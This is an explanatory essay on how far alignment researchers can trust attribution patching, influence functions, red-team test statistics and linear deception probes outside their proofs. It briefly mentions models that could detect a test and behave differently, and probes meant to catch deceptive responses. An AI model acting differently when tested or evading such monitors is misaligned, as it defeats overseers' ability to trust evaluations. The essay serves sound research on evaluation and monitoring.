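# When alignment researchers can trust tools used outside their theoretical guarantees

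## What a guarantee promises and what testing can put in its place

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Much of it depends on tools that estimate which training documents led a model to behave as it does, look inside a model for signs of deception, or estimate how uncertain a model should be about an answer. Mathematicians and statisticians developed many of these tools for small, well-behaved models and proved that they give the right answer there. Alignment researchers now use the same tools on neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, where the conditions in the proofs do not hold, so they have to decide how far to trust the results.

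A *guarantee* is a proved statement that a method's output is correct, or within a stated error, whenever the listed *assumptions* hold. The *regime* is the set of conditions under which someone runs the method, including the network's width, how far training has gone, and the kind of data used. The *target quantity* is what the user wants to learn from the output. *Ground truth* is the value of the target quantity obtained independently of the method, often with great effort.

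Suppose a developer wants to know how a model would behave without one particular document in its training data. The direct way to find out is to retrain the whole model without the document and compare the behaviour of the two models. An influence function is a formula that estimates this difference from the finished model alone. It is accurate for simple statistical models such as linear regression, but its accuracy is in doubt for large language models, and retraining one to check the estimate is unaffordable. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) argues that this problem is general. The largest models cost so much that developers can train each one only once, so researchers replace the ideal experiment with something cheaper, and every saving in computation introduces an assumption that may be hidden or even impossible to test.

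### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, its *parameters*. Training changes the parameters to reduce the *loss*, a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. The computer works out the *gradient*, which lists how fast the loss would rise or fall if each parameter were increased slightly. It then moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats.

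The *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how the slope of the loss changes as the parameters move around a given point. It has one entry for every pair of parameters, so for a model with a billion parameters it would have a billion billion entries. That is too many to store, so methods that need the Hessian have to approximate it.

*Activations* are the numbers a network computes as it turns a particular input into an output. They differ from one input to the next, while parameters stay fixed once training ends. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained network, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the basic difficulty that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers therefore want tools they can use after training to find out what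 the model has learned.

### Four ways a guarantee can lapse

A guarantee can stop applying when a mathematical limit is not reached, the data shift, the user's question differs from the one the result covers, or someone uses a local approximation outside the region where it is accurate.

Some theorems describe the limit as a quantity grows without bound, such as the amount of data or the number of units in each layer of a network (its width). Such a theorem may still describe real, finite networks well. But if it only describes the limit, researchers can't use it to determine how wide a network must be, or whether the error at a width of 4,096 units is a thousandth or a half.

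Data shift is a more familiar problem. Statistical guarantees usually concern new cases from the same source as the data used to fit or check the method, but users rarely limit themselves to that source. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of model editing, in which researchers alter a fact stored in a language model. The edit can fail when someone paraphrases the question.

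A result that answers the wrong question is harder to notice, because every assumption may hold and the number may be correct. König and colleagues describe an example from privacy research. Researchers want to know how much private text a model leaks after its main training, in which it typically sees each document once. Repeating that training is too expensive, so they fine-tune a finished model on the private text, going over it several times, and measure the leakage from that. The measurement is correct for fine-tuning but overestimates leakage from the main training, because models memorise more when text is repeated and tend to forget what they saw early in a single pass.

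Loose wording contributes to such mismatches. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the kind of evidence behind each claim. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported, for instance when a paper found that a component's activations correlate with a behaviour and then described the component as producing it. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which may just be the field's idiom, so it is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of false findings.

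A local approximation used far from the point where it was made shows what we can and cannot conclude when a guarantee no longer applies. A first-order Taylor estimate is a straight line that matches a function's value and slope at one point, called the base point. For example, let f(x) = x + x² − x³, with the base point at x = 0. The function is zero there and its slope is 1, so the estimate of f(x) is x. Taylor's theorem guarantees that the error is at most x²/2 times the largest absolute value of the second derivative between 0 and x.

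| Distance from base point | True value | First-order estimate | Largest error the theorem permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 | 20 |

At a distance of 0.1, the theorem places the true value between 0.09 and 0.11, which is good enough for most purposes. At a distance of 1, it places the value between −1 and 3, which is nearly useless, though the estimate happens to be exactly right. At a distance of 2, the estimate has the wrong sign. Someone with only the estimates and the error bounds could not tell that the estimate at 1 was accurate and the estimate at 2 was badly wrong.

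When a theorem's assumptions fail, it no longer gives a reason to trust the tool's output, but the output may still be correct. Researchers therefore can't cite the theorem as support or treat the failed assumption as proof that the tool doesn't work. They have to measure how well it works in their setting.

Two researchers took such measurements for *attribution patching*, a tool that relies on this kind of estimate. Interpretability researchers often want to know which internal components of a language model matter for a given answer. In *activation patching*, they run the model on two closely matched prompts, copy one component's activation from one run into the other, and see how much the answer changes. This gives the ground truth for that component, but each component needs a separate run, and *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that a large model can have billions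 of them. Attribution patching replaces these runs with a first-order Taylor estimate, which multiplies the slope of the answer with respect to the activation by the difference between the two activations.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the estimate with the exact measurement on fourteen combinations of model and task. The average error for the five most important components ranged from about 7% to about 69% of the spread of true effects, depending on the combination. In GPT-2, a small early language model, one component ranked 7th in importance by exact measurement but 27th by the estimate, so a user who took the estimate's top twenty would have missed it.

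Adding the next term of the Taylor expansion, which accounts for curvature, reduced the error in thirteen of the fourteen combinations. In the other, the error rose from 22% to 47% because the two activations were so far apart that the curvature at the starting point no longer described the path between them. The toy function behaves the same way. Adding its second-order term, x², improves the estimate at 0.1 from 0.1 to 0.11, but at 1 it changes the estimate from 1, which is correct, to 2.

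Zhang and Wang also built a warning signal, which divides the curvature term by the first-order estimate. A large value means the first-order estimate is probably inaccurate. They tested the signal on 3,600 estimates from the model Pythia-410M, where a moderately strict threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off. In the other 64%, the theoretical reason for worry was present but the error was smaller.

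How much an error matters also depends on what the user does with the estimate. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found only a weak correlation between estimated and exact effects. The estimates accounted for 27% of the variation in the true values and, on average, made effects look about twice as large as they were. Yet attribution patching still beat an established automated method at finding circuits, the sets of components that carry out a behaviour. Sorting components into important and unimportant is easier than measuring each one's effect, so even poor estimates of the effects can be good enough for sorting.

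### Five kinds of test

Comparison with ground truth is the most direct test. The researcher obtains the true value of the target quantity for a few cases, which takes more work, and measures how far off the easier method was. These cases can also be used to correct the remaining estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) used the errors on a small exact sample to correct the unchecked estimates, and cut the error in components' average effects on one task by 75% to 79%. The correction works only if the sample is representative, and can otherwise make the estimates worse.

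A null test runs a method where there is nothing to find and checks whether it still produces a finding. The usual subject is an untrained network with random parameters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making this a formal comparison, in which a result from a trained network must stand out from what the same method returns on a randomised copy.

A test on held-out shifts checks the method on data that differ from the data used to fit it in a way the researcher picks in advance, such as topic, language or prompt style. A pass is good evidence about shifts of that kind but weak evidence about others, and the shift that occurs in practice may be one that nobody thought to test.

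In an intervention, researchers change what the tool identified and check whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, detected a property accurately, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour. A successful intervention shows that the component can shift the output, but does not show whether other components could do the same.

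The last kind of test compares the method with a simple baseline, which can be doing nothing. Zhang and Wang tried a natural shortcut for their correction, using the curvature of the single neuron instead of the curvature of the whole network downstream of it. The shortcut would have looked like a refinement without a baseline, but its error exceeded 750%, far worse than that of the uncorrected estimates.

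None of these tests provides everything a proof does. A proof states the condition on which the result depends, so a user can check that condition before relying on the tool and can predict what will go wrong if the condition doesn't hold. Joshi and colleagues give this as the main reason to want guarantees even for methods that already work in practice. A test covers cases similar to those tested, and judging which cases are similar requires further assumptions.

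### What a clean result is worth

The simplest case is a test with no failures. The trials might be checks of a tool against ground truth, or harmful requests sent to a model to see whether it complies. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. At any higher rate, at least one failure would occur more than 95% of the time. So 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and 300 trials without a failure give a bound of 1%.

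The 3/n rule has a long history in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded their fellow surgeons of it when many were reporting keyhole operations with no complications, and advised using it for more than 30 patients. For smaller samples, the exact calculation is better. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which tests a procedure for evaluating AI systems, found no false alarms among 20 components and reports an exact bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, where 3/n would give 15%.

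Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests. AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a perfect score puts the failure rate below 0.57%, or about one in 174. That is useful for common failures but close to worthless for rare ones, because a model that fails once in 10,000 prompts would still get a perfect score about 95% of the time. Bringing the chance of such a false pass below 5% would take roughly 30,000 prompts.

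Those figures hold only if the trials are independent, and test prompts often are not. People tend to write many prompts from the same template, and a model that handles one of them will probably handle the rest. Kaur gives the standard correction from survey statistics. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of just 0.1 between their results, 300 prompts carry about as much information as 88 independent ones. This raises the bound from 1% to about 3.4%, though the correction is approximate.

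Someone also has to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends checking how thorough the search for adverse events was whenever a report lists none. If the grader of a test catches only half of the failures, 300 trials with no recorded failures bound the rate of noticed failures at 1% but the true rate only at 2%.

The hardest condition to meet is that the test cases come from the same source as the cases in deployment. Kaur shows that without some link between the two, there is no bound. Suppose a model fails only on one kind of request, which is very rare in the test but makes up almost all of what users send. A test of any size could then find no failures, even though the model fails nearly every time in use. Kaur also compared two standard sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared vocabulary,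 the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary conversations, so the comparison does not show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks, for which no large public collection exists. Even using the same prompts in testing and deployment is not enough if the model can detect a test and behave differently during it.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the chance that the next session with a model will show a kind of failure that testing has not yet found. It checks the bound in simulations that draw 3,000 sessions at random from a fixed pool of 4,961 recorded ones, so the sampling assumption holds by design and the bound can be compared with the true chance. A developer testing a model before release has no such pool, because the sessions that matter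 have not happened yet.

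## Influence functions: tracing a model's behaviour to its training data

An influence function estimates the effect of *leave-one-out retraining*, or training a model again without one example. Testing a million examples by retraining would take a million training runs, which influence functions avoid. But for most of the past decade, researchers have disputed how useful the estimates are for neural networks.

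### Deriving the formula

Write θ for the model's parameters, L(z, θ) for the loss on an example z, and J(θ) for the average loss over all N training examples. Training to the optimum gives parameters θ\*, where J is lowest. Now take a little weight ε away from one example z, so that the new best parameters θ(ε) minimise

J(θ) − ε L(z, θ).

At ε = 0 this is the original problem, and at ε = 1/N the example has gone. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

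∇J(θ(ε)) − ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiate this with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The first term gives the Hessian H times θ′(0), the rate at which the parameters move. The second leaves only the gradient on z, because everything else in it still carries a factor of ε. Therefore

θ′(0) = H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*).

Multiplying by 1/N gives the estimated change in the parameters when z goes. To find out what that does to the loss on some test case q, multiply by the gradient there:

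change in loss on q ≈ (1/N) ∇L(q, θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*).

A positive result means the model would do worse on q without z. The inverse Hessian gives extra weight to directions in which the loss is nearly flat. The other examples barely constrain the parameters in those directions, so removing one example can shift the parameters a long way.

The derivation treats θ(ε) as a smooth function of ε, and the implicit function theorem permits this near ε = 0 if the gradient at θ\* is zero and the Hessian there is invertible. The first condition requires training to have reached the optimum. The usual proofs also assume the loss is *strongly convex*, meaning it curves upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction. A strongly convex loss has an invertible Hessian. It also has only one minimum, so retraining from any starting point ends at θ(ε).

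Neural networks usually meet none of these conditions. Their losses have many minima, developers often stop training early, and the Hessian typically has directions of zero or negative curvature.

### A worked example

The formula can be wrong even when every assumption holds. For example, a model might be a single number θ, with loss ½(x − θ)² on a point x, fitted to nine data points at 0 and one at 10. The best θ is the mean, which is 1. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient on the outlier is 1 − 10 = −9. The formula therefore predicts that removing the outlier changes θ by −9/10, from 1 to 0.1, but the mean of the remaining nine points is 0.

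The error comes from the size of the step. The exact solution, θ(ε) = (1 − 10ε)/(1 − ε), is a curve, and the formula approximates this curve by its tangent at ε = 0. Removing a point means moving to ε = 0.1, where the tangent and the curve differ.

For a mean of N points, the formula gives (N − 1)/N of the true change from removing one point, which is 90% with ten points and 99.9% with a thousand. Since this fraction is the same for every point, the formula ranks the points perfectly even though it underestimates each effect. For k points removed together, the sum of their individual estimates is (N − k)/N of the true change, so the estimate is 1% too small when 1% of the data is removed and 50% too small when half is removed.

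### The first tests on neural networks

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method into modern machine learning. Statisticians had mostly used it on small datasets, in one case with 24 data points and ten parameters. Koh and Liang avoided building the Hessian by approximating H⁻¹∇L(q) with an iterative solver. The solver uses products of the Hessian and a given vector, each of which takes about as long to compute as a gradient. Each training example then requires only its own gradient and a dot product with the approximated vector.

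"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" first tested the method on logistic regression, where the theory applies, using 55,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. For one digit that the model misclassified, the paper selected the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence and retrained the model with each image removed, one at a time. The predicted changes in loss on that digit closely matched the actual changes.

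The next test used a small convolutional network, a type designed for images, with 2,616 parameters. Its training had not converged, and its Hessian had negative curvature in some directions. A *damping* term, which added 0.01 to the curvature in every direction, made the matrix usable. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

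That was encouraging, but the test was easier than it sounds. Koh and Liang retrained only for the 100 images with the highest estimated influence, whose effects were likely to be large. They also started each retraining from the already trained parameters and ran it for 30,000 more steps, so the network had little chance to reach a different solution.

In another experiment, a failed assumption did ruin the estimates. The loss of a support vector machine, a type of classifier, has a kink where the second derivative doesn't exist, so the formula greatly overestimated the effects. When Koh and Liang computed the influence with the kink replaced by a smooth curve that closely approximates it, the correlation between estimated and actual effects rose to 0.95.

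### Larger networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) pointed out in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that this 2,600-parameter network was one of the few deep networks on which anyone had shown the method to work. They repeated the comparison with retraining on a range of networks and datasets.

The first experiments used Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, for which the exact Hessian could be computed. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 when training included *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Since the Hessian was exact, the errors came from the formula itself.

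They also repeated the test on a small convolutional network much like Koh and Liang's. With weight decay, the estimates were again good for the most influential training images, but much worse for images with influence scores near the 30th percentile. Even among the top images, the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image.

The next table gives their results for larger networks on MNIST, as correlations between estimated and actual effects on the test image with the highest loss.

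| Network | With weight decay | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

Each figure comes from only 40 training images and one test image, so a correlation of 0.24 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.08 to 0.51. The drop from the two small networks to the rest is clear, but the order among the larger ones isn't. Results were better on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Most correlations there were above 0.6 for the test image with the highest loss, and three of the five networks had higher correlations without weight decay than with it. The method therefore works in some cases, but a user with a new network would have had no good way to tell in advance whether it would.

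### Splitting the error into five parts

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated why influence functions disagree with retraining. They started with leave-one-out retraining from scratch and changed one thing at a time until they reached the influence function formula.

The first change is to start retraining from the finished parameters instead of random ones. This makes no difference with a convex loss, but a neural network may end up at a different minimum, and the resulting discrepancy is called the warm-start gap. The next change is to penalise the parameters for moving away from their current values, which is what damping does in effect. This adds the proximity gap.

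The third change deals with unfinished training. If a developer stopped training early, further training will improve the network whether or not an example is missing, and this improvement can be much larger than the effect of removing the example. So Bae and colleagues replace the training objective with one for which the current network is already optimal. They call the difference this makes the non-convergence gap.

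The last two changes are ordinary approximations. One replaces the network with a linear approximation around its current parameters, which adds the linearisation error. The other solves the resulting equations only roughly, which adds the solver error.

After the third change and before the fourth, the procedure computes what Bae and colleagues call the *proximal Bregman response function*. In plain words, it takes the finished network and looks for nearby parameters that make the network worse on one example while changing its outputs on the training data as little as possible. Formally, it minimises

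(1/N) Σ D(new output, old output) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖².

The sum runs over the training examples, and D, a Bregman divergence, measures how far each output has moved. The second term rewards a higher loss on z. The third penalizes moving away from the finished parameters θₛ, and λ is the amount of damping.

For logistic regression, the influence estimates had a correlation of 0.999 with actual retraining. For a multilayer perceptron, a plain network of fully connected layers, the correlation was 0.032. The same estimates had a correlation of 0.974 with the proximal Bregman response function. A further comparison on MNIST gave similar results:

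| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from finished parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each experiment deleted only twenty examples, one at a time, and twenty pairs of unrelated numbers will show a correlation beyond ±0.44 about one time in twenty. The individual values in the first two columns therefore mean little, but the contrast with the last column is too large to be due to chance.

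The first three gaps accounted for most of the disagreement with retraining across tasks including regression, image classification and language modelling with a small model. In most of the neural networks, the linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people had assumed, and are not really fragile.

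### Is it a question users have?

The match is close partly because Bae and colleagues defined their new target quantity by changing the retraining procedure to remove the three largest sources of disagreement. The match does show that the linear approximation and the approximate solver introduce little error, which is useful to anyone trying to improve the algorithms, but it can't show whether the new quantity is worth knowing.

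Some users want what the proximal Bregman response function describes. Suppose a developer has to remove the effect of one document from a finished model without retraining it. The developer wants the model to do worse on that document and otherwise stay the same, which is close to the function's definition. Bae and colleagues also say that the function can find mislabelled examples, and finding those doesn't require an exact forecast of retraining.

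A developer who plans to filter the data and train a new model has a different question. The new run will start from random parameters, and nothing will keep its outputs close to the old model's. For this developer, the three gaps are errors, and the first column of the table is the relevant one. The same applies to someone who asks whether a model would still have learned to deceive if certain documents had been left out of its training data.

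Bae and colleagues reasonably object that when training stopped early, retraining from the finished parameters mixes the effect of removing an example with the effect of training for longer, when only the first matters. But a researcher can correct for this by training a control copy for equally long on all the data. Retraining from scratch for the original number of steps avoids the problem.

### Influence fades as training continues

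In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) examined each assumption to see which could be repaired. They found that convexity matters less than people had thought. If the Hessian at the trained parameters is invertible, then for a small enough change in an example's weight, there is a nearby point where the gradient of the new loss equals the gradient of the old loss at the trained parameters, and the formula approximates that point. If the Hessian isn't invertible, one can hold the parameters fixed along the flat directions and apply the formula in the remaining directions. But nothing guarantees that retraining will lead to that nearby point.

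"Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on What Influence Functions Do" proves an upper bound on how far apart two training runs can drift when one of them uses a slightly altered loss. The bound grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates, the step sizes used in training. Upper bounds like this are often far too pessimistic, so the paper also measures the drift when BERT, an early language model, and a ResNet image classifier are trained further with extra weight on 16 training examples. The drift was exponential, even though both runs saw the same batches of data in the same order.

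They then measured how long the influence estimates stay useful. They reduced the weight of 32 training examples, one at a time, continued training, and compared the predicted changes in loss on 16 test examples with the actual changes. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and stayed near zero. For the ResNet, it was never high and declined steadily.

Schioppa and colleagues concluded that influence functions can predict the effects of brief fine-tuning, and that comparing their predictions with full retraining is too strict a test. This considerably narrows the conditions under which researchers can rely on influence functions. It also helps explain Koh and Liang's result, since their retraining started from the trained parameters.

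Conjugate gradients, the usual solver in standard software, assumes that the Hessian has only positive curvature. In these experiments, its estimates had no predictive power at any stage, so Schioppa and colleagues had to switch to a related solver that doesn't need the assumption.

### When retraining is itself unreliable

So far leave-one-out retraining has served as ground truth, but it is a poor one for large models. Basu and colleagues tested influence estimates on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs. For two test images, they removed each of the 50 most influential training images in turn and retrained briefly. The resulting changes in loss had correlations below 0.15 with the estimates. They then trained the original model for the same extra time with nothing removed, and the loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. Changes like these can easily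 hide the effect of removing one photograph.

Even complete training runs on identical data give different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore treat a trained model as one draw from a distribution and ask how removing an example changes that distribution. On this view, a low correlation between influence estimates and the results of leave-one-out retraining may just mean that the random variation between runs is much larger than the effect of removing one example.

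Measuring the effect of one training example by retraining can take too many runs to be practical for a large language model. Suppose the loss on a test case varies between runs with standard deviation σ, and removing one example shifts its average by σ/100. Comparing n runs that include the example with n that don't gives a difference with standard error σ√(2/n). For the shift to be twice the standard error, n has to be 80,000, which means 160,000 training runs in total.

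Mlodozeniec and colleagues also recovered a limited guarantee. Differentiating through every step of training gives the exact sensitivity of a run to the weight of one example. They proved that, if the run settles at a minimum, this sensitivity converges to the influence formula plus a component along the flat directions of the loss. The proof doesn't need convexity, but it requires that step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and that the gradient of the removed example have no component along the flat directions. On a small regression task, the correlation between the formula and the exact sensitivity reached about 0.9 late in training.

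This is compatible with the exponential drift that Schioppa and colleagues measured, because two particular runs can end up far apart while the distribution they come from barely changes. Users can ignore the drift if they want to know how an example affects models trained this way in general, but not if they want to know how it affects one particular model.

### An exact calculation for a single run

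In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) instead removed the randomness by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that the training data alone determined the final model. They then differentiated the final loss with respect to the weight of every training example, working backwards through every step of training. This gives the exact influence without inverting a Hessian or assuming that training has converged.

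They tested it by dropping random subsets of the training data, retraining, and computing the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. For a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data removed, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and the existing methods did no better than guessing. Those methods included EK-FAC, a widely used approximation that treats the Hessian layer by layer and builds each block from smaller matrices.

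A first-order estimate can do well even though training runs drift apart exponentially, partly because Ilyas and Engstrom chose training procedures that respond smoothly to small changes in the data weights. Many standard procedures don't, and finding a smooth version can take work. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the method can't account for the data used in those steps. Accuracy also fell as they removed more data, as one would expect from a straight-line estimate, and the drop was clear by the time they had removed 20%.

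The calculation takes three to five times as much computing as training the model, and the user has to repeat it for every test case. This is practical for one worrying output from a fine-tuned model, but would take far too much computing for the main training of a frontier model. The result also applies only to one run with one random seed, though averaging over several seeds gives an answer about the training procedure in general.

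### Covariance in place of the Hessian

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the Hessian in another way. The method randomly samples parameter values near the final ones, favouring those with low training loss, and records the loss on every example for each sample. A training example has a strong influence on the test case if their losses tend to rise and fall together. The *Bayesian influence function* is the negative of the covariance between the two losses.

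This is closely related to the classical formula. Near a well-behaved minimum, the parameters vary according to a bell-shaped distribution whose covariance matrix is the inverse Hessian of the total loss. For small parameter changes, each loss changes in proportion to its gradient, so the covariance between two losses is the gradient of one, times the inverse Hessian, times the gradient of the other. In the worked example with ten data points, the Bayesian version again predicts a mean of 0.1 after removing the outlier. It is still a rate of change at the starting point, so it makes the same error when the step is large.

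The advantage of the Bayesian version is that its covariance still exists when the Hessian has no inverse. In retraining tests on networks of about two million parameters, it roughly matched EK-FAC but took about five times as long. On the largest language models Kreer and colleagues tried, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC for a small set of queries. They ran no retraining tests at that scale, so the speed comparison doesn't show whether it is accurate there.

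The method also relies on Langevin sampling, a random sampling procedure whose convergence guarantees may not hold for neural networks. Users must choose how tightly to hold the parameters near their starting point, with no good theory to guide the choice.

### A controlled test on language models

Most work on large language models has judged influence functions by whether the top-ranked documents look relevant. This is weak evidence, because a document can resemble a query without having contributed to the answer. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used retraining to test influence functions. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and removed every training sentence in which their filters detected it. They trained one model on the full data and another on the filtered data, and kept only the queries that the first model got right and the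 second got wrong. For those queries, the removed sentences as a group had made the difference. They then checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly.

The models used the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The grammatical tests used pairs of sentences, one correct and one not, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

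| Property | Best precision in the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" (quantifiers after "there") | 86% |
| "Which girls ran?" (word order in questions) | 51% |
| "Not … anymore" (words that need a negative) | 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself" (reflexive pronouns) | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on mixed public text | 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

For facts, these figures are far better than chance. Sindlinger and colleagues mixed the few sentences that mentioned a given fact with five million others, so a random choice would almost never have found one of the few. Still, about two thirds or more of the top ten sentences did not mention the fact.

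Some of those misses may have been useful to the model. The sentence "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it matches a male subject with a male pronoun. Most of the grammatical misses contained partial evidence of this kind. For facts, 66% of the top ten Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one of the two relevant things, such as Paris without France, and only 19% mentioned both. Whether the single mentions are errors depends on how models learn facts, which is not settled. Filtering out the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts by only about three percentage points, so the ground truth for facts is itself doubtful. In contrast, filtering lowered the largest model's accuracy on words that need a negative by 32 points.

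The simple baseline was BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. It scored 100% on reflexive pronouns, compared with 30% for the best influence method. It tied on question word order and lost on the rest. Its loss on facts is weak evidence against it, because the two sentences in a factual comparison differ only in the answer, so BM25 had only one word to search for. It did much better when it could use the whole correct sentence. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison by Chang and colleagues in which keyword search beat an influence method at finding sentences that state a fact.

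One part of the theory, the inverse Hessian, does help even when it is only crudely approximated. The weakest of the three influence methods ignored the Hessian and only compared gradients. K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, was best on all four grammatical properties, and a third method that also corrects for curvature was best on facts.

A developer investigating a real model would usually find this harder. For two of the four grammatical properties, the ranking needed a matching incorrect sentence as well as the correct one. Choosing what to measure is also hard when the behaviour is a trait rather than a sentence. Sindlinger and colleagues report a 2026 result by Kowal and colleagues, who found that measuring influence on the loss tends to pick out examples related to generic concepts in the query, while measuring influence on the concept of interest finds the relevant examples more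 directly. All of Sindlinger and colleagues' own results come from one random seed and from models far smaller than those in commercial use.

### Rankings, groups and single effects

The best-supported use is to rank training examples so that a person can inspect the top of the list. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails, and checking the most influential emails first found the errors faster than checking the highest-loss emails first. In another test, they removed most of the children from a set of hospital records so that a model would make mistakes about children. The four children left in the data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. Both models were logistic regressions, for which the theory holds.

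The evidence for neural networks is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Schioppa and colleagues tried to correct individual mistakes by changing the labels of the 50 most influential examples and fine-tuning on them for at most 50 steps. With BERT, this worked much better than using random examples with the same original label. With the ResNet, it raised the success rate by only about two percent. A poor ranking wastes some of an inspector's time, but the inspector can read each example before acting on it.

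Some evidence also supports filtering groups of examples. Removing a group has a larger effect than removing one example, so the effect is easier to distinguish from noise, and the developer can check the result by retraining a smaller model once. The high correlations from MAGIC are for groups, and even the weaker methods had some predictive value for groups on image models. But those groups were random. The most influential examples all push the model in the same direction, so removing them may well change the model more than removing a random group of the same size, and linear estimates become less accurate as the change grows. Sindlinger and colleagues showed that removing the right sentences can remove a behaviour, but they picked those sentences with a grammatical parser, not an influence function.

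Little evidence supports treating an influence score as the size of one example's effect. In Ilyas and Engstrom's tests, scores from existing methods were not of the right order of magnitude, and the researchers had to rescale them to fit on the same graph as the true losses. In the language-model study, Sindlinger and colleagues did not use the size at all, because they scaled every gradient to the same length to stop a few very large ones from dominating. MAGIC gets sizes right for groups of examples, but only for a fixed seed and a smooth training procedure. Yet some proposed uses depend on the size, such as paying authors according to how much their work contributed to a model. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken scores could lead to unfair payments and misplaced blame.

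## Linear probes: reading deception from a model's activations

A linear probe scores a model's activations for some property, such as deception, as the model runs. A model that writes a false answer may still have the true one in its activations, so researchers hope that probes can serve as lie detectors. Running a probe also takes very little extra computation, because the model has to produce the activations anyway.

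The theory behind probes makes much weaker assumptions than the theory behind influence functions, and researchers can usually satisfy them. But it guarantees much less than a safety monitor needs.

### How a probe works

To build a deception probe, researchers collect honest and deceptive responses and label each one. (Contrast-consistent search, a related method, tries to do without labels.) They run the model on every response and record the activations at one layer, which gives a list x of several thousand numbers for each token. The probe has one weight for each of these numbers, in a list w, and a constant b. Its score for the token is

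s = w·x + b,

where w·x means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Training picks w and b so that deceptive examples score high and honest ones score low. The usual procedure is logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability of deception, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and makes the correct labels as probable as it can while keeping the weights small. The model itself does not change. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a token lies along it.

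A response has many tokens, so the user has to combine their scores into one, most simply by averaging. The user then picks a threshold and flags any response that scores above it. The *false positive rate* is the share of honest responses that are flagged, and *recall* is the share of deceptive responses that are flagged.

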